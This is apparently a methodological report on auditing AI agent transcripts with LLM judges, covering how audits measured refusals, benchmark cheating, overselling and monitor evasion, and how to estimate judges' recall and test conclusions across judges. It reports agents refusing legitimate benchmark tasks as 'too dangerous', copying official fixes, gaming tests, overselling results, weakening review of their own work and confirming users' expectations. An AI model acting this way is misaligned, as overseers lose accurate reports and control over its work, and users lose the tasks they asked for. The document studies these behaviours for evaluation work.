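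Many rubrics ask for an explanation before the label. None of these experiments compares that order with the reverse, but they show that a good explanation doesn't guarantee a matching label. Brown's judges often reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong verdict. Dev and colleagues found so many mismatches between Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and its scores on AgentHarm that they replaced it with Opus 4.5. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on their instruction-following test.

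Asking one question per call removes any effect of question order. However, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges assessed criteria one at a time than when they assessed them all together. The difference was small, so the choice depends mainly on cost and on how each method compares with human labels.

On the instruction-following test, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as each member and had less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the improvement came from including good judges rather than from the variety of families. By contrast, Mohammadi found no measurable gain from a majority vote over three runs of one model. All three runs missed 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed.

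The evidence on chunking (splitting a transcript and judging the parts separately) is indirect. When told to check each step, Mohammadi's judge found every fault that left the reply unchanged without any splitting, but those runs had only about six steps. Longer transcripts may need chunking, though it could produce more false flags and separate a claim from its evidence. An analyst can test whether chunking helps by planting the same error near the beginning, middle and end of some long transcripts, then comparing recall and false flags with and without it.

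## Audits of real transcript collections

Evaluators who audit transcripts from real agents don't know in advance how many relevant cases a collection contains, and these cases are often rare. The reliability of the rate they estimate depends largely on which rows people check after the judge has labelled them.

### From a keyword search to a refusal scanner

Dubois and colleagues published a seven-step guide to log analysis in April 2026. The analyst states the purpose, collects the logs in a database, reads some of them, turns the question into signals that a reader could recognise, builds a scanner, validates it and then uses the labels. Reading comes early because the analyst doesn't yet know what the behaviour looks like. The guide recommends reading transcripts of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

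The guide's main example started with low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the agents' messages for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but other transcripts contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword. Different generations of models also worded their refusals differently, so a keyword count could have wrongly made one model seem more willing than another.

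The researchers replaced the search with a judge that chose between four labels:

- no refusal
- partial refusal, where the agent hesitates but makes real progress
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task

The judge read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried the judge on 10 transcripts and then on 10 more. In these trials, the judge sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the agent, so they clarified the prompt.

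The judge was validated on 400 transcripts that one researcher had labelled. Its F1 for refusal against no refusal was 0.998, and it chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. If 0.998 is the usual F1 for the refusal label, the judge made only one error in separating refusals from non-refusals, and at least 200 of the 400 transcripts were refusals. That test would be much easier than finding a behaviour that occurs in 2% of rows.

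The researchers then noticed some agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They decided that this was also an indirect refusal and changed the rubric. An almost perfect score had therefore coexisted with a gap in the definition. The person who labelled the transcripts presumably had the same definition in mind as the rubric, and in that case agreement between the two can't reveal what the definition leaves out. The published scores also seem to come from before the change. (The guide has some loose ends here: it names GPT-5 as the validated model but gives the scores of Sonnet 4, and it describes the validation set as a quarter of 1,247 transcripts, which would be 312.)

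Dubois and colleagues based the figure of a quarter on MALT, a dataset of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT because evaluators had little public data for measuring the accuracy of such judges. But a fixed share is a poor rule because the uncertainty in recall depends on the number of true cases. In a collection of 8,600 sessions where 1.8% are positive, a quarter (2,150 sessions) would contain about 39 positive cases, enough to measure a recall of 0.9 to within about 9 points. A random sample of 400 sessions would contain about seven.

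For rare behaviours, Dubois and colleagues recommend a stratified sample, drawn separately from passes and failures, confident and doubtful labels, and every category in the rubric. They also tell analysts to review rows the judge did not flag. If there are still too few cases, the analyst can first run a broader scanner, such as one that flags any use of the internet, and label what it finds by hand. The analyst then has far less to read, but will not see any cases the broader scanner missed.

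### Confirmed cheating as a lower bound

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating and published the results in December 2025. It counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is built, in a way that undermines the measurement. The agent needn't have broken an explicit rule.

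The judge described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) uses a rubric that lists the known cheating risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. A separate label marks cheating that led directly to a successful solution. The prompt also contains the run's original score and the intended solution, such as the official patch for a coding task. Three models judge each transcript and give every detection a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

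Averaging removes many one-off false flags, but it can also remove real cases that only one model detected. If a model that finds no cheating counts as 0, a detection with scores of 10, 0 and 0 (average 3.3) drops out, as does one with scores of 7, 7 and 0 (average 4.7).

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reports. NIST gives these shares of all transcripts:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of transcripts |
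|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a genuine fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

Because humans reviewed the cases the judge flagged, false flags shouldn't inflate these rates. CAISI acknowledges that the judge may have missed other cases, so NIST labels the rates as lower bounds.

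The counts behind them are small. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for 2,490 transcripts. The judge found two cases of reading newer code, both by OpenAI's o3, and five of gaming the tests, all by o4-mini. The overall rate of gaming the tests was 0.2%, but o4-mini's rate was 1.0% and the other four models' was zero. If the judge missed a single case by GPT-5, that model's true rate would be 0.2% instead of zero.

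These rates are also far below the 63% that Cursor reported for retrieved fixes. But Cursor's figure is a share of one newer model's successes on a different benchmark, whereas CAISI divided by all transcripts, including failures. An analyst can't use either audit's figures as a typical rate of cheating.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. In one of CAISI's comparisons, all 14 models tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, some of them in most of their runs, and none succeeded. CAISI describes human validation only for successful cheating, so the figures for attempts may depend entirely on the judge. The table above would badly mislead an analyst who wants to know how often agents try to cheat.

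CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with an "overzealous" judge. Early versions used simple criteria, such as flagging any internet search or any success that differed from the reference solution. People reviewed the results, tightened the rubric and saved their labels for later validation. Starting with too many flags makes sense because reviewers can remove the false ones but don't see the cases a judge misses.

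Missing context caused many of the errors. The judges struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had solved its task, so CAISI gave them the score. They also flagged legitimate solutions to hacking challenges as unintended until CAISI supplied the intended solutions, which made the judges significantly more reliable. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions reduced false flags further. CAISI gives no before-and-after error rates, so the size of these improvements is unknown.

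### Severe misbehaviour in real coding sessions

Unlike benchmarks, the 8,600 coding sessions in Transluce's 2026 study had no reference solutions, because they came from people's everyday work. The study measured overselling and "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the review or monitoring of its work without the user's permission.

Transluce had Claude Fable draft a full rubric for each behaviour from an informal description, some annotated transcripts and a few finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours. People then reviewed the draft and rewrote it where necessary. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read some of those flagged as severe and revised it again. They also compared the judge's output with their own hand labels on a small set of sessions.

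After several rounds, Transluce added a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenge the severe flags. For each one, Sol wrote the strongest case that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the flag. People reviewed the disagreements and adjusted the rubric. The final judge, Claude Opus 5 with high reasoning effort, found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

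Transluce designed the whole procedure to limit false positives. The challenger looked only at sessions already flagged as severe, so it could remove flags but not add them. Under the rubrics, the judge also must not call a case severe if the evidence is unclear. These rules should raise precision but will probably lower recall. Suppose 200 sessions contain severe overselling, and the judge flags 200 sessions, 140 of them correctly. If the challenger overturns 50 false flags and 10 correct ones, precision rises from 70% to 93%, but recall falls from 70% to 65%.

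Transluce did not publish precision, recall or the results of the comparison with hand-labelled sessions. It also did not make clear whether Sol only helped to improve the rubric or also screened the final flags. But it released the full rubrics and the data, so someone else could label a random sample and measure the errors.

Transluce found lies of omission hard to detect because the judge has to check the entire transcript for the missing step, so recall is a particular worry. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons.

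The denominator is uncertain too. Transluce gives the rates as shares of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset, but in its conclusion it applies them to all 8,600 transcripts, which also include its own staff's sessions with coding agents. *SWE-chat* reports 6,000 sessions in the dataset and describes it as still growing. A rate of 1.8% means about 108 sessions out of 6,000, or 155 out of 8,600.

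Counting by session affects the result. Under the overselling rubric, one misleading claim is enough for a session to count, so a long session has more chances to count than a short one. SWE-chat's 6,000 sessions contain more than 63,000 user prompts, so if 108 sessions each had one severe case, that would be about one case per 580 prompts. Many sessions had no monitoring or review for an agent to weaken, so the monitor-evasion rate among sessions where it was possible must be higher than 1.9%.

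One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases, possibly because that person's instructions contained unusually explicit review rules. Treating the 6,000 sessions as independent gives a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.35 percentage points around the 1.9% rate. But leaving out this user would cut the rate to roughly 1%, assuming the user contributed only a small share of the sessions. The usual margin is therefore much too narrow for any claim about developers in general. An analyst should resample whole users instead of single sessions, or at least report the rate with and without the largest contributor.

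Different models also worked on different, non-random sets of sessions, and Transluce warns that comparisons between the models are unreliable. A model whose users asked for riskier changes could have a higher rate even if the judge made no mistakes.

A later study, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), did publish a human check of similar judges. It used three, each for a different behaviour. For each judge, an annotator who couldn't see its labels reviewed ten runs: four it had flagged, three it hadn't and three borderline cases. Two of the judges matched the annotator on every run the annotator could decide.

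The paper presents this as a way to detect gross errors, which is reasonable. Even ten matches out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74%, and borderline cases are much more common in such a sample than in the full collection. The third judge disagreed with the annotator, which the paper attributes to the annotator ignoring some file edits as unimportant although the rubric counted any edit. That may well be right, but re-examining only the disagreements will reveal only the errors that made the judge look worse, while mistakes that the judge and the annotator share will still be counted as agreements.

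### Precision without recall

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, and used GPT-5 in Docent to label 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. Each benchmark had six rubrics, covering instruction violations, tool failures, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, verification and cheating. They measured precision but not recall, and explained why.

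People checked at least 30 flagged runs for each of three rubrics:

| Benchmark | Rubric | Flagged runs checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Instruction following | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench | Verification | 31 | 1.00 |
| TAU-bench | Instruction following | 36 | 0.94 |

The paper's text names SciCode as the third benchmark, but its table lists TAU-bench. With 31 correct flags out of 31, the true precision could still be about 91%. Kapoor and colleagues didn't measure recall because finding a miss means reading a long and complex transcript in full, whereas checking a flag is much quicker. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 apply one of the AssistantBench rubrics. Its labels agreed well with GPT-5's (kappa 0.82), but both models may have missed the same cases.

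Kapoor and colleagues later excluded TAU-bench from their analysis of failures and reliability, which left human checks for only two of the 15 rubrics behind the published rates. They report no human check of the cheating rubric, so their examples of cheating are better evidence that it happens than of how often it happens.

High precision is not enough to support some conclusions. The judge flagged an instruction violation in 67% of failed AssistantBench runs and 45% of successful ones, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that such violations explain many failures. If the judge detects a larger share of the violations in runs that visibly went wrong, that difference in recall will account for part of the 22-point gap. To rule this out, someone would have to label both flagged and unflagged runs, separately for successes and failures.

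A rubric can also make a label correlate with failure by definition. On AssistantBench, the judge flagged an environmental barrier in 56% of failed runs but only 2% of successful ones. But the rubric applied this label to runs that ended without a final answer and whose failure had no other listed cause, so a successful run could hardly qualify. The label may correctly identify browser crashes, but the 24-fold difference is weak evidence of how much crashes contribute to failure.

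Log analysis in the same audit led Kapoor and colleagues to discover that the official TAU-bench agent had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. They had already spent about $1,000 on TAU-bench runs, and they discarded all of that agent's results. One confirmed case was enough to prove the leak, so the judge's recall didn't matter.

### An audit that also sampled unflagged rows

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, followed the seven-step guide and measured recall as well. They built scanners for four kinds of flaw:

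- access to the answer, where the agent can get information that lets it skip the task
- tool failure, where something in the environment breaks
- guessing, where the range of possible answers is too small
- unclear answer format, where a correct solution may fail because the instructions are vague

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rated the severity of each flaw in every transcript from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a flag. After finalizing the prompts, Mohl and colleagues tested them on transcripts they had not used during development. They aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark.

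Flagged transcripts were rarer, so people read a larger share of them. Mohl and colleagues corrected for this by giving each reviewed transcript the weight

weight = transcripts in its group / transcripts reviewed in its group

If people review all 25 flagged transcripts and 25 of 250 unflagged ones, each missed case they find counts as ten. These are the corrected results:

| Flaw | Cases people confirmed | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
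|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 62 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Guessing | 19 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Weighting the stratified sample changes some results substantially. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of unclear answer format, an unweighted recall of 70%. But the six it missed came from groups in which people had read only a small share of the transcripts, so each stood for many others. The weighted recall is 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

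Of the flaws, access to the answer most resembles the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro. In one confirmed case, Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the repository's history during a SWE-bench Verified run and reproduced it, including the comments. As a judge, GPT-5.4 found 70% of the cases of answer access, but more than 60% of its flags were wrong. Sonnet's flags were right more often, but it missed more than half of the cases. Counting a case as found if either model flagged it raised recall only to 75%.

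Many false flags came from mistaking normal features of a benchmark for problems. CORE-Bench leaves software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure. In Tau2-bench, where a customer and an agent exchange messages, GPT-5.4 flagged ordinary messages as leaks of privileged information. It gave one case the highest severity score, while Sonnet and the human reviewer both gave it 0. The development transcripts contained no such conversations, so this problem appeared only in the final test.

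Mohl and colleagues let reviewers see the scanners' output during that test. A persuasive explanation may have led a reviewer to accept a doubtful flag, and a clean verdict may have led them to read an unflagged transcript less carefully. Either effect would make the scanners look better than they are. But reviewers found some of the flaws difficult or impossible to spot without help, so blind reviewers might have marked correct flags as false. An audit could address both problems by collecting blind labels first, letting reviewers revise them after seeing the judge's evidence, and publishing both versions.

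Mohl and colleagues also wanted about 100 confirmed cases per flaw, enough to give a margin of about 8 points for a recall of 0.85. They got between 10 and 62, even after deliberately reviewing more flagged transcripts. For tool failures, the interval for GPT-5.4's recall runs from 42% to 100%.

They had tried to create more cases of cheating during development by placing the official solution where the agent could find it. The agents often ignored it and worked honestly, sometimes failing the task. A transcript from a leaky environment therefore doesn't always contain cheating, and labeling every such transcript as cheating would have counted the honest runs as misses by the judge.

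### How many misses can clean rows rule out?

A judge can miss many sessions even if an audit finds no misses in a random sample of those it didn't flag. Suppose a judge flags 155 of 8,600 sessions, and people confirm that every flag is correct. They then read 300 random sessions from the 8,445 unflagged ones and find no misses. At 95% confidence, the judge could still have missed about 80 sessions, or about a third of those it should have flagged.

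But the upper limit for samples without any cases applies here too. If it allows a 5% chance of an empty sample, instead of the 10% that Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of rows read. For 300 rows, that is 1%. This is a low rate, but 1% of 8,445 is 84 sessions. The judge may have found only 155 of 239 cases, a recall of 65%. Reading more rows helps slowly:

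| Unflagged rows read, no misses found | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 249 | 38% |
| 300 | 84 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 86% |
| 1,500 | 17 | 90% |

If the 300 contained a single miss, the best estimate would be 28 misses in the whole table and a recall of 85%. But up to about 133 misses would be plausible, and that many would put recall at 54%.

All these figures hold only if the reader recognises every miss. In their own planning, Mohl and colleagues assumed that people catch 80% of violations. With such a reader, 300 clean rows would allow up to 105 misses instead of 84, and recall could be as low as 60%. Showing that a flaw affects less than 5% of transcripts is easier. They calculated that this takes about 75 clean human reviews, or 120 clean results from a scanner that catches only half the cases, provided that people check and remove false flags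 in both cases.

Reading the most suspicious unflagged rows finds more misses per hour than reading random ones, but it can't replace the random sample. Suppose an overly sensitive judge flags 800 sessions, including the original 155, and people read the other 645 and find 45 more cases. The original judge's recall can now be at most 155 out of 200, or 78%. If people then read 300 of the remaining 7,800 sessions at random and find no cases, those 7,800 could still contain another 78 misses. The original recall would then lie between 56% and 78%.

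Whether 300 clean rows are enough depends on the claim. They are enough to show that the behaviour is uncommon, because with 155 confirmed cases and at most 84 misses, it occurs in between 1.8% and 2.8% of the sessions.

Comparing two agents is much harder. Suppose each agent has 4,300 sessions, agent A has 100 confirmed cases and agent B has 55, and the 300 clean rows are split into 150 for each agent. Up to 2% of either agent's unflagged sessions, or about 84, could then be misses. Agent A would have between 100 and 184 cases and agent B between 55 and 139, so the audit wouldn't rule out that B misbehaves more often than A.

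## Re-analyses that test whether conclusions survive a change of judge

A claim that agent A cheats more often than agent B usually rests on one judge model, one rubric and one threshold. A re-analysis checks how much the claim depends on these choices. The analyst has a different judge relabel the same transcript rows, reruns the same statistical test, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

### Thirty-seven tasks and 18 models

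The largest test of this kind used social-science texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They gave each task to 18 models with five to seven prompts, which produced 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Each compares how often a label occurs in two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. If the human labels gave a p-value below 0.05, the difference counted as real. A judge's labels could then produce a false positive, miss a real difference or reverse its direction. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion is

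risk = (false positives + misses + reversals) / 2

The sum is halved because it adds rates with two different denominators. False positives are a share of the hypotheses without a real difference, while misses and reversals are shares of the hypotheses with a real difference.

| Judge | False positives | Misses | Reversals | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
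| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The larger models missed fewer real differences, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest one. High accuracy on individual texts didn't guarantee a correct conclusion, since several tasks had an F1 above 0.93 and a risk of a wrong conclusion above 50%. Errors were most common when the p-value was near 0.05.

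Baumann and colleagues also asked how often someone could get a wrong result on purpose by choosing the model and prompt. They could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences. These high rates are not very surprising with at least 90 combinations to choose from, but a false positive was still available for 69.7% of the hypotheses when the choice was limited to the seven best models.

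Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, but the regression explained only 15% of the total variation, so this is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rewording one prompt without changing its meaning changed the results by 3 to 28 percentage points.

### Is the risk really one in three?

A researcher's blog reply, *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely between judges but questions the study's error rates. The study treats the human labels as correct, although some may be worse than a good model's. About half of the hypotheses compare groups of texts that were split automatically, for example by whether they contain a certain word. Few researchers would test these hypotheses, and the word that defines the group may influence the judge. The significance threshold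 also adds to the error count, because the study records a false positive if the human labels give p = 0.06 and the judge's labels give p = 0.04, even though the two estimates may be almost identical.

Baumann and colleagues found no link between the risk and how well human annotators agreed. But they had already removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so most of the tasks with a known agreement score had a perfect one, which left little variation to test.

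*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) re-analysed two published studies instead of testing artificial hypotheses. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human raters' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays instead, all eight sets of scores still showed a significant benefit, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, which is 20–57% smaller. The model that agreed best with the human scores didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44.

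The other study found that Russian state television tends to credit officials with good economic news. Re-analyses with some models reproduced this result, while those with other models suggested that state television was more likely to blame officials for bad news.

Yang and Wang use a simulation to show that an accurate judge can bias an estimate more than a less accurate one. The true effect of a drug on a side effect was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy gave 0.37 and 1.43, because the first mostly missed side effects in treated patients and the second mostly missed them in untreated patients. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this pattern, which is called differential error.

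### When the human labels are in doubt

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue that a judge is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person. They and 13 models independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. The models disagreed with each other mainly on the texts that divided the researchers. For one task, a clearer rubric raised human agreement from 0.27 to 0.64.

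These results support fixing the rubric before blaming the model. But they don't rule out differential error when an analyst compares two groups.

Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating each rate twice, counting the cases that remain arguable first as positives and then as negatives. Suppose agents A and B each have 1,000 runs. A has 60 clear cases of cheating and 30 arguable ones, while B has 40 clear cases and 25 arguable ones. A's rate is then between 6% and 9%, and B's is between 4% and 6.5%. B could be worse only if nearly all of its arguable cases counted and almost none of A's did, which is unlikely under a single rubric.

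To find arguable cases without reviewing every row, researchers look for rows where several models disagree and have people check a random subset. This could overlook important cases in long transcripts, because the models will all agree that a run is honest if they all miss the command that copied the fix.

### Do statistical corrections help?

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels that varied the texts people labelled, the choice of model and the statistical method. Replacing some of the judge's labels with human ones, without any correction, left the false-positive rate at 30–38%. Using 100 human labels and none of the judge's reduced it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that has people label more of the texts on which the judge is likely to be wrong, reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

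However, correcting for the judge's errors led to more missed differences, up to 60 percentage points more than without a correction. Part of this increase reflects real uncertainty, which uncorrected intervals understate because they ignore the judge's errors. Overall, using 1,000 human labels and no judge gave the lowest risk, about 20%.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* is more favourable to corrections. It compared regression coefficients with those from a fully human-labelled dataset, repeating each test 250 times. Prediction-powered inference came closer to the fully human-labelled results than using the sampled human labels alone, at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning was usually closer still, but it did worse than human labels alone on a misinformation dataset, and the paper found no explanation. The tests began at 200 human labels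 because the methods were unstable with fewer.

The two studies measured different things. A correction can move an estimate closer to the truth and still fail to detect the difference at p = 0.05. The blog reply also cites a separate re-analysis by Yang, Xu and others, which found that design-based supervised learning needed around 800 to 1,000 human labels before it became useful in most studies. An analyst with 100 human labels and a mediocre judge should probably report the estimate from those labels alone.

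Corrections can also fail when the evaluator uses earlier results to choose what to compare next, because most assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on those results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to rankings built from comparisons chosen this way.

### What applies to agent transcripts?

Baumann and colleagues estimated the 31% risk from tweets, news articles, manifestos and survey answers, not from queries over agent transcripts. The models they used are now old, and they limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. A current judge that can reason before answering may do much better, especially on factual questions such as whether the agent ran the tests.

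Other differences make transcripts harder to judge. A judge can more easily miss evidence in a long transcript, and arguable cases stay in the table instead of being removed beforehand. The judge's error rates are also likely to differ between agents, because agents vary in how they write and how long they work.

Direct evidence on agents is limited. The best judges of phone transcripts ranked entries with widely spaced scores in almost the same order as people did, but changing the judge shifted the success rate on Ma and colleagues' tool-use transcripts by up to 23 points. Large differences between agents will therefore often survive a change of judge, but differences of a few points may not.

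### How an analyst's choices can change the answer

The choice of score threshold can also change the conclusion, as can the judge model and the rubric. Suppose 80 of A's 1,000 runs and 60 of B's get a suspicion score of 6 or more, but only 25 of A's and 35 of B's get 8 or more. A seems to cheat more if the threshold is 6, but B does if it is 8.

Excluding rows can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 of B's 1,000 runs are too long for the judge, and B cheated in 30 of those and 45 of the others. Leaving out the long runs gives B a cheating rate of 5%, while the true rate is 7.5%. If A's rate is 6% and none of its runs are too long, B appears to cheat less often than A when it actually cheats more often.

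An analyst can make such choices honestly and still bias the result, for example by checking the rubric for mistakes only when the result is surprising. The usual remedy is to revise the rubric on a pilot set, write down the rubric, model, threshold and exclusions, and then run the judge on transcripts outside that set.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a stricter version. The researcher publishes the full plan and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the prompt for that model. They tested this on two questions with no real effect to find: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. False findings failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the first question and 32 of 44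 for the second.

In the food test, 44 of 184 valid combinations of model and setup (24%) met the threshold for a false finding. If these were all due to chance, 76% would fail to repeat on the next model, which is close to the observed 73%. Rechecking with another model therefore seems to work mainly because a chance result is unlikely to occur twice. It would catch fewer false findings caused by a rubric that misleads every model in the same way.

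The median wait for a new model was about ten days, and analysts would also need to validate a new judge against human labels. If their agents produce new transcripts every week, it is simpler to specify the whole analysis now and apply it unchanged to next week's runs.

### When a coding agent writes the query

In Docent, a coding agent usually writes the SQL, drafts the rubric and picks the judge model, and the analyst's request may influence these choices. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an AI analyst's skill from its integrity, meaning whether its conclusions hold up under pressure, and argues that reliable analysis needs both.

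The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarises two integrity tests. In the first, coding agents checked whether published social-science results could be reproduced. A prompt that encouraged confirmation raised their accuracy on reproducible results from 62.1% to 74.1%, but reduced their detection of non-reproducible ones from 90% to 60%. In the second, confirmatory wording increased the share of verdicts supporting a claim from 10% to 90%. The agents' statistical analysis stayed the same, but they left out a rule for deciding what counted as support, which someone checking only the code could have missed.

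The first of Transluce's two safeguards is the analysis plan. Someone who reads the plan should be able to spot a filter that drops long runs or a rubric that favours one agent. But users can make approval automatic by default, and the coding agent's script can override a user's preference with `auto_approve=True`, so analysts who rely on review should check the script for that setting. SQL steps run without approval regardless of the setting.

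A reviewer who sees only the final plan also can't tell how many rubrics the agent tried first. Transluce's usual workflow helps because it adds new steps to the script instead of replacing old ones. The analyst can ask the agent to keep every attempt and list any it removed.

Transluce's other safeguard is to ask the judge for measurements instead of confirmation. To find out whether a model spends less time exploring files before it starts coding, the analyst has the judge estimate how much exploration each transcript contains, then looks at a chart of the estimates. This keeps the hypothesis out of the judge's prompt and leaves the conclusion to a person. The evidence on confirmatory prompts supports this advice, although Transluce doesn't report testing it.

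One of Transluce's sample prompts asks for the main reasons why one Codex model "underperforms" another. That is fine for finding possible explanations once the scores show a gap, but it is a poor way to establish that a gap exists. An analyst can replace the agents' names with codes until the rubric and exclusions are final, so that the coding agent is less likely to favour the expected answer.

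### A robustness check with three judges

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether A copies fixes more often than B, and has 1,000 successful runs by each. Before running the full query, the analyst chooses three judges from different model families and two wordings of the rubric. Both wordings must define copying in the same way. If only one counts a fix that the agent found but didn't use, they measure different things, and the analyst can learn little about the judge from a change in the answer.

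The analyst names judge 1 with wording 1 as the main analysis, because it did best on a separate validation set. These are invented results, with 95% margins that cover sampling error only:

| Judge | Wording | A flagged | B flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.0% | 13.0% | +5.0 ± 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 16.0% | 12.5% | +3.5 ± 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 21.0% | 17.0% | +4.0 ± 3.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 19.0% | 17.5% | +1.5 ± 3.4 |
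| 3 | 1 | 15.0% | 14.0% | +1.0 ± 3.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 13.0% | 15.0% | −2.0 ± 3.0 |

An analyst who ran only the first combination would report that A copies fixes 38% more often than B and that the difference is statistically significant. A has the higher rate in five of the six rows, but the judges may share errors, so these rows aren't five independent pieces of evidence.

The analyst should also check how often individual labels agree between the two wordings, which *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls "inter-prompt reliability". If judge 3 changes 12% of its labels when the wording changes but its flip rate is only 5%, the wording affects the labels, and the analyst should read some of the runs whose labels changed.

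To check the gap, people label 300 random runs from each agent without seeing the judge's answers. They find copying in 16% of A's runs and 15% of B's, a gap of 1 point. On the same runs, the main judge flags 19% of A's and 13% of B's. It overcounts A by 3 points and undercounts B by 2, and together these errors would explain the whole 5-point gap in the table.

Prediction-powered inference combines both sets of labels. With a weight of 0.7 on the judge, the corrected gap is

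1.0 + 0.7 × (5.0 − 6.0) = 0.3 points

Here 5.0 is the judge's gap on all runs and 6.0 is its gap on the labelled sample. If the judge's labels correlate at 0.7 with the human labels, the margin is about ± 4.7 points, compared with ± 5.8 for the human labels alone. Even if people labelled all 2,000 runs, the margin would be about ± 3.2, so detecting a gap of 1 or 2 points would take more runs as well as more labels.

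If all three judges charged Astra's prices, the six combinations would cost about $7,900, or about $5,500 if each judge reads both wordings after a cached transcript. An analyst with less money could run the other five combinations on a random subset, but the margins of error would be wider.

The report could then read:

> The judge chosen in advance flagged copied fixes in 18% of agent A's runs and 13% of agent B's. Across three judges and two wordings, the gap (A minus B) ranged from −2 to +5 points. After correction with 300 human labels per agent, the gap was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 5.0. These data don't show which agent copies fixes more often.

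The analyst should publish this summary with the full table, both rubrics, the exact model versions, the number of excluded runs for each agent and any combinations tried outside the plan. Thomas and colleagues warn that analysts can select robustness checks as freely as they select the main result, so readers also need to know when the analyst chose these six. According to the blog reply, nobody can list every reasonable judge and prompt. The range from −2 to +5 covers only the combinations in the table, and another judge could give a result outside it.
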